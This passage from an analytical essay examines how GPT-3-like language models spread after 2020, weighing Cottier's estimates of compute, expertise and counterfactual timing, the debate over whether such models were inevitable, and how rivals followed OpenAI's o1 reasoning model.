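Language was a larger difference. Naver and the Chinese laboratories had to collect text that OpenAI had hardly used, and Naver also had to rethink how to divide words into tokens. The difference in language also makes performance hard to compare. *Yuan 1.0* reports training losses of 1.64 for Yuan, 1.73 for GPT-3 and 2.49 for PanGu-α. But loss depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so Yuan's lower loss does not mean that it predicted Chinese better than GPT-3 predicted English.

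Wu Dao 2.0 is the least like GPT-3 of the models in the table, because sparsity changes both the engineering and the meaning of the parameter count. GLM-130B's training task also differed significantly from GPT-3's, although most of its training passages still required it to continue a text. Among the dense models, data probably made the largest difference to performance, as Gopher's lead over GPT-3 on reading tasks suggests.

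These differences are evidence of original work, but mostly on how to build a large language model for a particular purpose. They do not show that the laboratory had decided independently of OpenAI's example to build one.

### How a withheld model spreads

OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights or training software, yet rebuilding the model became steadily easier. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade. At first, only one developer has the model, and nobody else has all the knowledge and resources needed to make it. Other developers then publish tools, data, smaller models and details of their methods. Each publication supplies some of what was missing, until another developer can build the model.

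Cottier scored four kinds of publication from 1 to 5 by how much they had sped up this process:

| What developers published | Score | How it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Software for training large models | 5 | It contains working solutions that a paper can only describe |
| Methods and settings in many separate papers | 4 | One paper often supplies what another leaves out |
| Smaller models of similar design | 3 | They show exactly how to write the code |
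| Text collections | 3 | They save the work of gathering and cleaning text |

The scores are his judgement, not measurements. Smaller models score only 3 because the papers already described the designs, and because a team that wants a much larger model normally has to train it from scratch.

EleutherAI built GPT-NeoX-20B using OpenAI's settings, software from Nvidia and Microsoft, and its own experience with smaller models. It had also assembled the Pile, a dataset that Meta then used in part to train OPT. No single publication was enough for either project. A laboratory could therefore help others build a model by releasing a tool or a dataset, even if it kept its own model secret.

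The cascade explains later projects better than earlier ones. When DeepMind trained Gopher in late 2020, the GPT-3 paper was six months old and Nvidia had not yet published its improved Megatron. DeepMind needed less outside help because it had its own software and experienced engineers.

### What held developers back

According to Ben Cottier's research for Rethink Priorities, computing power was the main obstacle to developing a GPT-3-like model, followed by expertise in machine learning and engineering. He estimates that compute made up 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries, with a 90% interval of 64% to 98%. Data and ideas were not significant bottlenecks, because most of the ideas were public and gathering the raw text for GPT-3 would have cost about $660,000, roughly 1/31 of the cost of compute for a whole project.

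Salaries understate the importance of expertise, however, since a company may be able to afford engineers and still not find them. Cottier thinks a core team needs at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of parameters. An inexperienced team also wastes compute, as his formula for a project's compute budget shows:

budget = K × Q × p × d / U

Q is the compute for the final run, and p is the rental price of each operation on a chip running at full speed. U is the fraction of that speed the team achieves, d is the fraction of the rental price it pays, and K is the project's total compute divided by that of the final run. For GPT-3 on A100 chips, Q × p is about $0.82 million. A leading laboratory with its own machines might have K = 2, d = 0.3 and U = 0.5:

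0.82 × 2 × 0.3 / 0.5 ≈ $1 million

A less experienced team that rents its chips might have K = 5, d = 0.63 and U = 0.3:

0.82 × 5 × 0.63 / 0.3 ≈ $8.6 million

Fewer failed attempts and better use of the chips account for a factor of about four, and cheaper access to chips accounts for the remaining factor of two. Cottier admits that the formula is too simple, but it shows why one cannot fully separate compute from expertise.

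The ranking also assumes that OpenAI had already published its results. Google and DeepMind already had the means to build such a model, and Cottier thinks their main obstacle was not realizing how useful it would be. He therefore ranks publicity about GPT-3 first among the things that sped up the spread of these models, ahead of donated compute and open software.

David Luan's account adds an obstacle missing from Cottier's ranking, which is that without focus, even a well-known idea could fail to get the thousands of chips it needed. On the Latent Space podcast, Luan described the usual approach to AI research before 2017 as "you and your three best friends" writing a paper. OpenAI instead chose a few large goals and pursued them whether or not the work was novel.

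Image generators offer a rough check on the importance of compute. Small developers matched DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, much sooner than anyone replicated GPT-3. Cottier notes that one of their models, Stable Diffusion, took about a sixth of GPT-3's compute and used chips up to six times as efficient, which made it about 36 times cheaper. But Meta used the same type of chip for OPT, its GPT-3 replica, so a fairer estimate is that Stable Diffusion was about six times cheaper than a replica. Image generators also need simpler methods of dividing a model among chips, so their faster spread may reflect easier engineering as well as lower cost.

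### Organisations that could have built a model but did not

The table includes only organisations that built something. Cottier guesses that thousands of companies and most governments could have paid for the compute. By September 2022 he had found only 13 GPT-3-like models, some of them from the same developer.

Apple was one of the richest companies in the world but had announced no such model by the end of 2022. Amazon came closer in August 2022 with AlexaTM 20B, which did better than GPT-3 on some tests. The model has only 20 billion parameters and a separate encoder for reading the input, so it falls outside Cottier's category.

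Some public laboratories had more than enough chips. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee opened its Summit supercomputer in 2018 with 27,648 of the V100 chips that OpenAI used for GPT-3. At the speed OpenAI achieved per chip, the whole machine could have done GPT-3's computation in:

(3.14 × 10^23) / (27,648 × 25 × 10^12) ≈ 4.5 × 10^5 seconds ≈ 5 days

In practice it would have taken longer, because coordinating so many chips is hard and many research groups shared the machine. Still, the United States government owned the necessary hardware two years before the GPT-3 paper, and as far as is known, nobody trained a model like GPT-3 on it in that time.

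Cottier was more than 80% confident that Google Research, DeepMind and OpenAI could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 for about $2 million in compute, and gave Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Baidu at least a 10% chance each. All seven had experienced teams, and all had built or helped to build a model of roughly this kind by then, if the higher compute figure for ERNIE 3.0 Titan is right. The comparison is partly circular, because he judged their ability in 2022, when most of these models were already public. But it suggests that money and chips seldom led to a large language model without the right engineers, and that nearly every organisation with all three built one within two years of GPT-3.

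The organisations that did not build such models are weak evidence that the task was too hard, because most had no known plan to attempt it. They are better evidence against the view that computing power alone made these models inevitable.

### Models that nobody published

Secrecy biases the list in the opposite direction, because the list may be missing independent discoveries that were never published. Cottier considered whether a rival was about to announce a similar model in May 2020 but held it back after OpenAI published, to make it more original. He thought this less than 50% likely, since the extra work would probably have taken under six months and no such model appeared in that time.

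Six months is too short a limit, because DeepMind kept Gopher private for a year, and a company that decided its model was no longer worth announcing might never have published it. The stronger argument is that many people, including Luan, have since changed employers and spoken about this period, and none is known to have described such a model.

At least two developers at leading laboratories told Cottier informally that unpublished results sometimes leak to people at rival companies. A team that began before May 2020 might therefore have heard something about GPT-3, and its start date and reference list would not show this. Cottier knew of no case in which anyone had stolen or leaked a GPT-3-like model, but a thief would have reason to hide the theft. He also thought it plausible that an intelligence agency had secretly trained such a model, though he knew of no example.

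## Would similar models have come without OpenAI?

Nearly everyone who trained a large language model after May 2020 had read the GPT-3 paper, but they may have been able to build their models without it. How much later similar models would have appeared depends on which events one assumes did not happen.

| Imagined change | What rivals would still have had | What they would have lacked |
|---|---|---|
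| OpenAI trains GPT-3 but publishes nothing about it | GPT-2, OpenAI's scaling laws, rumours, and staff who change jobs | Evidence that few-shot prompting works well in a very large model |
| OpenAI never exists | The transformer, Google's T5 and Meena, and the scaling studies by Hestness's and Rosenfeld's groups | GPT-3, OpenAI's scaling laws, and GPT-2, on which Nvidia and DeepMind both built |
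| Nobody knows the scaling laws | GPT-2 and whatever larger models people dared to train | A forecast that a much larger model would predict text better |

If OpenAI had never existed, its researchers would have worked elsewhere, and some of them would probably have had the same ideas there. Dario Amodei, for instance, had already worked on large speech models at Baidu. If nobody had known the scaling laws, OpenAI would have had less reason to train GPT-3, so its rivals might have had no GPT-3 to follow.

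People who say that such models would have come anyway can mean that somebody would have built one eventually, that it would have happened by a certain year, or that it would have looked like GPT-3 and spread in the same way. The first claim is hard to doubt, because Meta's final training run for OPT cost less than $2 million by Cottier's central estimate, and better chips kept lowering the price. It is much less certain when such a model would have appeared and what form it would have taken.

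### How early GPT-3 came

Cottier estimated that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than a well-informed observer would have expected, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. The figure is a weighted average of three guesses:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

The 25 months come from data collected by Epoch, a research group that tracks how much compute AI models take. Cottier removed GPT-3 and everything after it, then extended the trend in compute until it reached GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP. He did this with five different trend lines:

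| Models in the trend | Growth in compute per year | Date it reaches GPT-3's level | Months after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep-learning period | 6 times | October 2021 | 17 | 0.4 |
| Language models, recent years only | 13 times | February 2021 | 9 | 0.2 |
| All AI models, whole period | – | February 2023 | 33 | 0.2 |
| All AI models, recent years only | 2.5 times | October 2026 | 75 | 0.1 |
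| Unusually large models of all kinds | 2 times | March 2022 | 22 | 0.1 |

The weighted average is 24.9 months. (The 75-month figure should be 77, the number of months from May 2020 to October 2026, but correcting it adds only 0.2 months to the average.) Cottier considered this figure very noisy and left it out when he worked out the uncertainty, but he kept it in the average, where it supplies 7.5 of the 25 months. Without it, the other four average 19 months, and the final estimate falls from 11 months to 9.

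The two-month guess allows for record-breaking models lying above the trend by definition. Cottier noticed that language models with about ten times the typical compute were fairly common, so he estimated when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute and got late July 2020. He gave this guess half the weight because it came closest to what he wanted to know, although he had judged the range by eye.

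The 12-month figure comes from a researcher at an AI safety laboratory, who told Cottier in an offhand remark that GPT-3 "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier". The remark concerns GPT-3's effect on other laboratories, not what people had expected beforehand.

The answer depends heavily on the weights:

| Average trend (25 months) | Upper range (2 months) | Researcher (12 months) | Result |
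|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 11 months |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 13 months |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 15.5 months |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 6 months |

Whether GPT-3 was ahead of its time depends mainly on whether we compare it with the typical model of the period or with the largest. The largest seems the better comparison, since a single ambitious laboratory would have been enough to produce a similar model. By Cottier's main trend line, GPT-3 took about 14 times as much compute as a typical language model of May 2020. Meena, four months earlier, took about 11 times as much as a typical model of that time. In compute alone, GPT-3 was therefore hardly ahead of its time. OpenAI was unusual in spending that compute on a very large general-purpose model.

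Cottier's interval is also too narrow. He put a margin of 10 months on either side of each guess and treated it as a 90% interval, but 10 months is the standard deviation of his trend estimates. In a normal distribution, one standard deviation either side covers only 68% of cases. Combining the three margins as if they were independent gives:

10 × √(0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 6 months

This reproduces Cottier's range of 5 to 17 months. A true 90% margin would be about 16 months for each guess and 10 for the average, which would make the range roughly 1 to 21 months. Cottier also acknowledged that two of the three guesses use the same data, which is another reason to widen the range.

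### How long another laboratory would have taken

Cottier separately estimated how long another developer would have taken to discover either the scaling laws or a model about as capable as GPT-3 if OpenAI had not published its papers on them. His estimate was six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He started from the 11 months and lowered the figure because Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer, had not found GPT-3 surprising, and because interest in large language models had been growing since 2018 in a way that the compute trend did not fully capture. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about the plans of Google and DeepMind.

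He used the same six-month figure for how much GPT-3 had sped up the work at DeepMind and Google, but the two estimates do not fit together well. DeepMind did not finish Gopher until December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, even with the "organizational push" that Irving described. Without a six-month speed-up from GPT-3, Gopher would have been ready in about June 2021, 13 months after the paper. Cottier's interval for the speed-up puts that date anywhere from January 2021 to June 2022. Since no other laboratory is known to have been closer to a similar model, about a year seems a better central guess than six months.

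Cottier estimated the delay in a world without OpenAI's two papers. The delay would probably have been longer if OpenAI itself had never existed, because DeepMind started from GPT-2's design and Irving had come from OpenAI.

Cottier concluded that multiple discovery played no significant part in the spread of GPT-3-like models, even though he thought somebody else would soon have made one. These views are compatible because a multiple discovery requires a second group to reach the result independently, and no group that followed the field could do so after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. His claim that another group would soon have succeeded concerns what would have happened if OpenAI had not published.

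This is still a strong claim. If rediscovery is equally likely in each six-month period, a 50% chance within six months implies a 75% chance within a year. Even a 12-month wait would imply a 50% chance within a year, compared with Clancy's 2% to 3% for an ordinary idea. A short delay is therefore plausible only if GPT-3 was an exceptionally attractive target that several capable laboratories were already approaching.

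### Rivals with the means but not the conviction

Gwern argued in 2020 that Google and DeepMind were not approaching a model like GPT-3. They had the hardware, the budgets and the people, but he thought they lacked "the courage of their convictions". GPT-3 had taken only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program. AlphaGo Zero took an estimated 1,860 petaFLOP/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above Cottier's minimum for a GPT-3-like model.

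Gwern thought that DeepMind, unlike OpenAI, expected to build intelligence by reproducing the abilities of a brain one module at a time. Its researchers would gladly enlarge a module once they had found the right algorithm for it, but they saw no reason to expect general abilities from one huge text predictor. OpenAI had less money and could not have beaten DeepMind at the modular approach, so it had less to lose by betting on size.

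Gwern also pointed out that people often fail to use powerful computers for purposes that later seem obvious. When he looked for deep-learning research on the American government's Summit supercomputer, he found almost nothing outside materials science and biology. But one of his examples shows that conviction is not enough either. Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, tried to train a neural network as a student in about 1981 and gave up after roughly two days. Gwern calculated that the attempt used as much computation as a 2020 chip performs in 0.8 milliseconds.

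On 26 October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern added that no new dense model had exceeded even the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG. He left out sparse models such as GShard because he doubted that they learned the same things as a dense model with the same number of parameters.

Less than four weeks later, DeepMind was training Gopher, which is 16 times larger than Turing-NLG. Gwern was right about the models that the public knew of, but he was wrong to infer from the absence of others that DeepMind was not interested. He had also thought that a successor to GPT-3 was probably not "brewing away" on Google's chips.

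Gopher is weaker evidence against his account of the time before GPT-3, because by then OpenAI's success had added the push that Irving described. Still, if DeepMind's doubts had been very strong, one outside result would hardly have led to such an expensive training run within six months.

In his later essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalls that researchers first scoffed at GPT-3 and half a year later said they had predicted it all along. The same hindsight may have affected anyone who said in 2022 that GPT-3 had been unsurprising, as Turc did.

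### The case that models were growing anyway

Some readers disagreed with Gwern in online discussions in the summer of 2020. One argued that companies did not need a theory of intelligence to build larger models, because larger models worked better and so made money. Nvidia had trained its 8.3-billion-parameter model almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have built Turing-NLG mainly to test its DeepSpeed software. On this view, such companies would have reached GPT-3's size one paper at a time, at most "a handful of years" after OpenAI.

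Gwern replied that many companies could have gained an advantage from neural networks long before they became popular in 2012, but had not. He accepted that others would eventually have scaled up their models, but thought a few years mattered a great deal for who would lead the field and for anyone trying to forecast it.

The growth in model size before GPT-3 allows a rough check on Cottier's figure of 11 months. The record parameter count rose elevenfold in the year up to Turing-NLG. At that pace, somebody would have reached 175 billion parameters in early 2021, about nine months after GPT-3. The two figures are close, but this calculation uses only one year of growth and starts from OpenAI's own GPT-2.

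Models could also have grown by becoming sparse, using only some of their parameters for each input. Another participant noted how quickly Google had gone from GPT-2's size to T5's and would not have been surprised by a trillion-parameter model before the end of 2020. Google did train one that October, the Switch Transformer, but it was sparse.

Even after GPT-3, companies spent less than some observers expected. In the summer of 2020, one writer predicted that GPT-3 would lead within months to projects a hundred times larger. Nine months later, the same writer admitted that reality had fallen well short of this. Google's PaLM, in 2022, used eight times as much compute as GPT-3. Since rich companies did not spend as much as they could even after a famous success, it is hard to believe that they would quickly have done so because of spare computing power alone.

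### Is the order of inventions fixed?

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all jobs, make the broadest argument that no single laboratory matters much. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone decides.

Barnett and colleagues reason that every invention depends on earlier ones, which limits what can come next, and that somebody usually takes the next step soon after it becomes possible. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found the same way of making aluminium in 1886, and British and German engineers built jet engines separately in the 1930s. Isolated societies also converge. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years when they met, yet both had irrigation, currency,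 street grids and tax officials. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology, but not that they can forgo one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage.

They apply this to language models in two sentences. From Nvidia's revenue, they infer that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They do not show the calculation, but GPT-3 fits a similar pattern. Summit had enough chips to train GPT-3 in 2018, about two years before OpenAI published it.

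Such short gaps are expected if available compute leads quickly to models. But OpenAI closed both gaps, so they show only how fast the field moved with OpenAI in it. The dispute is about how fast it would have moved without OpenAI. The examples also leave out inventions that people could have made but did not, so they cannot show how often a gap stays open.

Falling prices are a better argument for the determinists. Gwern himself suggested that a project needs some combination of resources and fanaticism, so it needs less fanaticism as resources become cheaper. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the boom in deep learning, ran on two gaming chips that a student could afford. With each year that nobody built a model like GPT-3, more organisations could have built one without risking so much. This limits how long the delay could have lasted, but the limit can't be put at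 a particular number of months.

### Choices and self-fulfilling beliefs

In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Workshop Labs co-founder Luke Drago does not dispute the figure for GPT-4. Drago agrees that one technology makes another possible and that many people may then see the opportunity at once, but disputes that they must all take it. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but moved their goods without them, and that the recipe for the Romans' very durable concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years.

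Drago also argues that the AI industry came from choices that did not follow from economic incentives. Google published the transformer even though keeping it secret would have been more profitable. Donors promised OpenAI a billion dollars without expecting a return. OpenAI released ChatGPT even though most people there did not believe it would succeed. According to Drago, these decisions brought general intelligence "decades closer".

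The choices are good evidence that timing was not fixed, since different decisions could easily have slowed progress. The estimate of decades is much less well supported. Drago's evidence is that experts now expect advanced AI far sooner than they did in 2020, but this change doesn't show how much any one decision contributed. For GPT-3 alone, Cottier's figures and the growth in model sizes point to a delay of months or perhaps a few years. Barnett and colleagues could accept a delay of that length without giving up their main claim.

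Drago's strongest objection is that the determinist claim is nearly impossible to disprove. If people develop a technology late or never, a determinist can always say that its advantages were not decisive. Likewise, the claim that somebody would have built GPT-3 "eventually" cannot be tested without a date.

Fisher and Severini (2025) described another problem in *Making AI Inevitable*, nine months before the Mechanize essay. They argue that confident predictions of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that matches people across many kinds of task, rest on beliefs about history as much as on technical knowledge. Anyone who thinks that such a system is certain to come has a strong reason to build it first. If enough powerful competitors think it is certain, they may bring it about.

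Fisher and Severini do not discuss GPT-3, but their argument fits what happened before and after it appeared in May 2020. Before then, few people thought very large language models were inevitable, so there was little pressure to be first. Afterwards many people did, and companies and governments began to worry about falling behind. OpenAI may therefore have helped make large models inevitable by building one.

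They also give an example that suggests caution about trend lines like Cottier's. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a curve to the spread of the internet and expected the share of users to settle at around 72%. In the United States it has since passed 90%. A trend in compute is even less lawlike, because it depends on decisions by a few laboratories. OpenAI made some of those decisions, so compute might have grown more slowly without it.

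### Why later models are poor witnesses

The many later models add little evidence that GPT-3 was bound to appear, because their makers all knew about GPT-3. They show that many organisations had enough money and skill to build such a model, but not whether any would have started without the existence proof that Wiener described.

However, such a model could be overdetermined without a dozen independent discoverers. One would have been enough, because whoever came first would have given everyone else the same proof. Suppose that five laboratories were able to build it and that each had the same yearly chance, p, of deciding to do so unprompted. The chance that at least one would decide within t years is:

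1 − (1 − p)^(5t)

| Each laboratory's chance per year | Within one year | Within two years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 72% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | More than 99% |

Nobody knows p, the share of laboratories that would have taken the risk in any given year, so the figures only illustrate how much depends on it. If p was one in five, similar models would soon have appeared without OpenAI, but if it was one in fifty, they might have taken many more years.

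The formula also assumes that the laboratories decided independently, but their researchers read the same papers and had seen the same disappointing gains from Turing-NLG, so if one laboratory was doubtful, the others probably were too. Shared doubts make a long wait more likely. Cheaper chips shorten the expected wait by raising p each year.

### What might have been different

Even if another laboratory had soon built the first very large model, it might not have resembled GPT-3. Google was putting much of its effort into sparse models and chatbots, and the DeepMind team wanted language models for safety research. Any of these teams could have trained a model with a similar amount of compute without testing whether it could learn new tasks from a few examples. OpenAI had a reason to look for this ability because it had already seen a weak form of it in GPT-2.

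The public might also have waited much longer to use such a model. DeepMind kept Gopher private for a year after training it, and Anthropic held back the first Claude. OpenAI let selected outsiders use GPT-3 within weeks of publishing the paper. If DeepMind had finished first, in mid-2021, and again waited a year to announce its model, outsiders would not have heard of one until 2022.

The effect of ChatGPT was even harder to foresee. In May 2022 Gwern predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let people use their models directly. He later called this his most important wrong prediction, because ChatGPT frightened them into allowing it within months. He thought that nobody inside or outside OpenAI knew how popular a somewhat improved InstructGPT with a convenient web page would be, and that without ChatGPT, the same effect might have required a model as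 good as GPT-4. ChatGPT was therefore probably harder to replace as a product than as a model.

### A later comparison: reasoning models

OpenAI gave its rivals much less help with its next major change of method. On 12 September 2024 it announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics exam, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o.

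| | GPT-3, May 2020 | o1, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Size and shape of the network | Published | Not published |
| Training data | Mixture published, books only vaguely described | Not published |
| Training method | Described in detail | Described in outline, as reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning |
| Effect of more compute | Charts and formulas | Charts showing gains from longer training and longer thinking |
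| Examples of the model's output | Yes | Yes, including full chains of reasoning for a few problems |

OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of reasoning from ordinary users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Even so, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot presented models of the same kind, R1 and Kimi k1.5, in January 2025, four months after o1's first release. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers on a 15-question mathematics exam, against 12.0 for a December 2024 version of o1.

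*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, an OpenAI paper from February 2025, says that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot "independently" showed the value of training a model to reason. This presumably means that they did the work themselves. They already knew from OpenAI's o1 that the approach worked, since o1 had been public for four months when they published their results.

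DeepSeek may have had more direct help. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, saw "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had used distillation, training its model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Sacks gave no details. DeepSeek later denied training R1 on OpenAI's outputs, and outside researchers quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* found its rebuttal convincing. One of them, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure, but thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 showed that the method probably works without such outputs. Although those attempts are good evidence about the method, they are weaker evidence about whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs.

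Rivals seem not to need a full recipe to build a similar model. In this case, a striking result and a short description were enough. If OpenAI had announced GPT-3's abilities in 2020 but withheld the details of its design, it would probably have delayed its rivals only a little.

DeepSeek and Moonshot released reasoning models four months after OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, so their work is a poor test of what would have happened if OpenAI had said nothing. Conditions had also changed since 2020. DeepSeek could start from its own strong language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and by 2024 few laboratories still doubted that more compute would improve their models. The four months may also cover only the last part of the work. If DeepSeek or Moonshot was already training models to reason before September 2024, reasoning models are closer to a multiple discovery than any of the models that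 followed GPT-3.
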